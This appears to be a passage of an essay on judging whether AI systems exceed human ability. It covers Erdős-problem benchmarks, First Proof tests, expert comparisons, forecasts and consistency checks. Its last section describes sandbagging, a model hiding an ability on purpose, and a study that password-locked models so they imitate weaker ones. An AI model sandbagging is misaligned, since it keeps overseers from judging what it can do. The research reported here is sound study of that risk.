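| #74 | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 |
| #126 | 4 of 4 attempts | $154 to $249 |
| #1 | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| #548 | 1 of 3 attempts | $363 |
| #571 | 1 of 3 attempts | $617 |

Astra solved both problems every time it tried, always for less than $300, so its two official successes weren't lucky. We still don't know how it would do on a different set of hard problems, or whether the other four models would have solved anything with a second try.

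The table also shows how much the score depends on the spending limit. Problem #1 dates from 1931 and is probably the oldest Erdős problem that was still open. Astra disproved the conjecture during the benchmark run itself, but the result didn't count because it cost $405. Astra was able to spend that much only because OpenAI hadn't yet published its prices, so Epoch AI metered its spending at another model's prices, which were about half as high. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected the score afterwards, but they couldn't correct for the effect on Astra's behaviour of a budget display that showed about $140 left when it had really spent $300.

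Requiring Lean proofs can also hide a model's mathematical ability. The model may find the right argument but run out of money while formalising it, especially if it first has to rebuild standard theorems missing from Lean's library. The Lean statements may also contain errors, as Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) acknowledges.

### From 3% to 25% in two months

All the attempts with Astra cost more than $220,000 in total, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. Spending about eleven times as much raised the number of solved problems from two to five. On 56 of the other 63 problems, Astra completed 172 attempts without success.

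Other people and systems soon did better. By 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 problems (25%) had solutions. Epoch AI credits OpenAI's October release with many of these, but doesn't say how many.

The 3% measures how often one model succeeds on its first try with $300. The 25% counts everything anyone had managed by any means, including stronger models, more money, repeated attempts and possibly human help. Anyone who took the 3% as the limit of what AI could do that autumn would have underestimated it by a factor of eight. A fixed budget is useful for comparing models and tracking their progress, as Epoch AI intended, but it can't show what a determined company could achieve with an unreleased model.

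Each solution also makes the benchmark a little less useful, because later models may have learned it in training. Epoch AI can leave out problems solved before a model's training cutoff, but the remaining ones are fewer and probably harder.

### Ten problems that people had already solved

FrontierMath Erdős has no useful human score. Bloom chose only open problems, so the human success rate was zero by design. The First Proof project instead uses research problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published.

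*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of four systems on ten such problems. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Three academic teams supplied the others, which were harnesses, or programs that organise the work of publicly available models. The organisers ran every system themselves, with 24 hours for all ten problems and no human help. Thirty experts then graded the answers without knowing which system had written them, and at least two experts read each answer.

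For seven of the ten problems, at least one of the four systems gave a passing answer, meaning one that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that the best single system got six or seven right.

The human score of ten out of ten is as artificial as the zero on the Erdős list, because the organisers accepted only problems that their contributors had solved. They also checked beforehand that several leading models couldn't solve the problems quickly. Nature reported that the systems fell short of top mathematicians' problem-solving skills, but no mathematician attempted all ten problems. A specialist in probability would probably struggle to solve even one of the geometry problems in a day. If the contributors had swapped problems and had 24 hours, they might well have scored far below seven.

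The contributors' records allow a better comparison, since each had to estimate before the test how hard their problem was. Larry Guth had spent the equivalent of three to four full days on his, and none of the systems made substantial progress on it. Another problem had taken three mathematicians working together four to five weeks, and one system solved it with a new approach that impressed the referees. The time people need to solve a problem is therefore a poor guide to whether an AI system can solve it.

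Prior knowledge explains some of the results. Richard Schwartz contributed a variant of a question about paper Möbius bands. He had worked on the original question for about four years, off and on, and had published his solution. He thought that a good graduate student who knew his proof could solve the variant fairly quickly, but that someone who didn't might need years. Three of the four systems solved it, all by adapting his published proof. Several of these answers reused his wording and even his labels without citing him.

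A third batch of ten new problems followed in October 2026. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports scores of 9 for the harness ProofCouncil, 7 for GPT-6 Astra, 4 for MerLean, 3 for Siege and 0 for Humanize. It warns against combining these scores with those from the second batch, because the problems and the scoring had changed. Siege, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, submitted only five answers, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). The five problems it left unanswered counted as zero, while a wrong answer could score as low as −1. Three correct answers out of five may be more useful to a mathematician than four out of ten, because someone has to read the wrong ones.

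Astra's 7 out of 10 on First Proof is compatible with its 2 out of 68 on the Erdős problems. People had already found short proofs for all of First Proof's problems, usually within weeks or months. Mathematicians had failed for decades to solve most of the Erdős problems, and some of these may have no short proof.

### The best of 24 experts

Comparing AI with people who attempt the same tasks gives more relevant evidence for a claim about human reach. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) recruited 24 experts for eight open-ended tasks in AI research. The experts and the models designed experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing as the best expert attempt on each task, meaning it needed less than half as much computing to do as well.

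Comparing the model with the best attempt is much stricter than comparing it with the average one. But if each expert had attempted only one task, for example, there would be only about three attempts per task, and the world's leading specialist might do better than the best of them. The result also covers only one part of research. Being good at writing code or noticing bugs would not have helped an expert, because the coding agent did that work.

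The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that trend was smooth, the models matched the best expert attempts less than four months before Opus 5.5 reached 2.3 times the efficiency of those attempts. The same experts would have beaten the best model of early 2026, so this kind of comparison goes out of date quickly.

### Why the same models fail at ordinary work

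Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own staff's work and published the results in November 2026 in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of the marks and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

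Epoch AI set the standard and did the grading, so another employer might have been easier to satisfy. Still, these are among the strongest public models, and they come from the two companies whose models had solved famous problems in mathematics.

Much of the explanation is that a discovery needs only one success, while a job needs almost everything to go right. OpenAI's model could fail on more than 3,600 problems and still produce a historic collection of theorems. An employee who failed at nine tasks out of ten would soon be fired. Even a low error rate adds up over a long task. If a report takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, it will get all of them right only 36% of the time.

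Reliable checking also makes repeated attempts much more valuable. Suppose a model finds a proof on 1% of its attempts. With 300 independent attempts and a program that recognises correct proofs, it has a 95% chance of success. Without a way to tell good answers from bad ones, 300 attempts are hardly better than one. There is no equivalent of Lean for checking whether a report emphasises the right finding. Epoch AI found that the models preferred their own output to better human work, so they couldn't just write many drafts and choose the best.

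The same difference affects training, because a company can let a model practise on millions of problems with answers that a computer can check, but has far fewer clear signals about what makes a research question worth asking. Employees also know things that nobody has written down, such as which errors their colleagues care about. These two facts may explain why a model can be more efficient than experts in *TasteVal*, where the goal was fixed and measurable, and still disappoint an employer.

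### Targets named in advance

People who choose a success after the event will naturally choose an impressive one. Suppose there are 100 famous open problems and an AI has a 2% chance of solving each. It has an 87% chance of solving at least one, which will make the news, but only a 2% chance of solving a particular problem named beforehand. Solving a problem named beforehand is therefore much stronger evidence that a system is good at hard problems in general.

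The Riemann hypothesis is the best-known example. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, says that people had named it more often than any other problem as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. He argues that until it was solved, you could reasonably suspect that AI was solving only those famous problems that happened to be easy for it.

This is a good argument, but it relies on Yudkowsky's memory of what people said over three decades. Others had named different targets, and there seems to be no complete list. No one had agreed on how much human help would be allowed, and a number theorist chose the direction of the successful proof. Bloom's 68 problems are less famous but better targets in this respect, because he published the list and Epoch AI set the rules beforehand.

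Forecasts can show how surprising a success was. In July, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a proof in the 2040s, and a week before the announcement they expected it in about 2035. Mowshowitz points out that many forecasters don't update their numbers regularly, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, but still well after 2026.

They had less excuse after 6 October, when OpenAI released the first proof that the zeros of the zeta function lie in a narrower strip, more than six weeks before the full proof. The number theorist Frank Calegari wrote at the time that nobody had imagined proving so strong a result without also getting the Riemann hypothesis. Even Claude was overconfident, putting the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05% when someone asked.

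A bad forecast shows that people misjudged the problem, the AI or both. It doesn't show which, or how far the proof was from human reach. People can also overreact to a surprise. Within about a week of the announcement, a betting market's estimate of the chance that someone would settle the P versus NP problem before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. The problem is whether every puzzle whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Mowshowitz calls the jump an overreaction, though he thinks the earlier 5% was too low.

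### When the graders may be wrong

Human graders are a problem for any test of superhuman ability outside games and formal proofs. Imagine an expert who marks an AI's answers to yes-or-no questions by comparing them with their own. The expert is right 90% of the time and the AI 98%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on

0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.02 = 88.4%

of the questions, because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question also match. The AI therefore gets a mark of 88%, which is lower than the expert's true accuracy. A worse system that had learned to copy the expert's mistakes would get 100%.

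The safest solution is to wait for real outcomes, such as whether a forecast event happens or a protein attaches to its target. This takes time, and each outcome provides only a little information. If an AI is right in 60% of its disagreements with the best human forecaster, an evaluator needs about 200 independent disagreements to have an 80% chance of detecting the AI's advantage.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) suggest a faster method in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. They check whether a model's answers contradict each other, which reveals a mistake even if nobody knows the right answer. In their tests, a strong chess engine sometimes gave very different evaluations of positions that were equivalent by symmetry. GPT-4 predicted that a sports record would get worse and then better again, although a record can only improve. An AI judge granted a defendant bail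 only after the researchers added a crime to the defendant's record.

Such a contradiction puts a lower limit on the size of the error, even if you don't know who is really winning. If an engine gives White a 70% chance in one position and a 40% chance in its mirror image, at least one estimate must be wrong by 15 percentage points or more.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) developed this idea in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measuring a contradiction by how much money a trader could make from it. Suppose a forecaster gives each of the two main American parties a 60% chance of winning the presidency. A trader could sell the forecaster a bet on each party for 60 cents, with a payout of $1 if that party wins. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, so the profit is at least 20 cents whoever wins. Forecasters with fewer contradictions also tended to be more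 accurate when their forecasts were compared with the actual results.

These checks can reveal mistakes but can't prove that a system is superhuman. Someone who believes a consistent but false theory will pass all of them, and training a model to pass them may only make its mistakes more consistent. Failing a check doesn't prove that a system is worse than people, since human experts contradict themselves too. KataGo, for example, badly misjudged looped groups but was still far stronger than any professional in normal games.

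### When no artifact appears

The absence of a remarkable result also doesn't prove that a system lacks an ability. How strongly it counts as evidence depends on how likely a capable system would have been to produce a result that people noticed. Suppose you initially think there is a 50% chance that a system is capable. If a capable system would have had a 20% chance of producing a remarkable result by now, seeing none lowers your estimate only to 44%. If it would have had a 95% chance, your estimate should fall to about 5%.

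The first figure is more realistic when nobody has tried very hard. In the second First Proof batch, Abouzaid and colleagues found that a well-designed harness could produce better mathematics than the underlying model did by itself, though at substantial expense. A test of the model alone would have missed that improvement. A strict $300 limit would also have hidden that Astra could settle Erdős's 1931 question for $405. A single attempt at #548 or #571 would probably have failed, since Astra solved each only once in three tries.

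A system's failure is more informative if the testers used good prompts, several harnesses and a generous budget, and if the system solved slightly easier problems under the same conditions. Even then, a few failures can't rule out a low success rate, and a low rate may be enough for a company that can afford thousands of attempts.

A system may also perform below its ability. A language model trained to imitate ordinary human writing may give ordinary answers even when it could give better ones. A model could even hide an ability deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. To study this, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Further training on a few good examples was often enough to bring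 back the hidden ability without the password. But this may not work for abilities beyond those of the people who write the examples, which are the ones that matter most for a claim about human reach.
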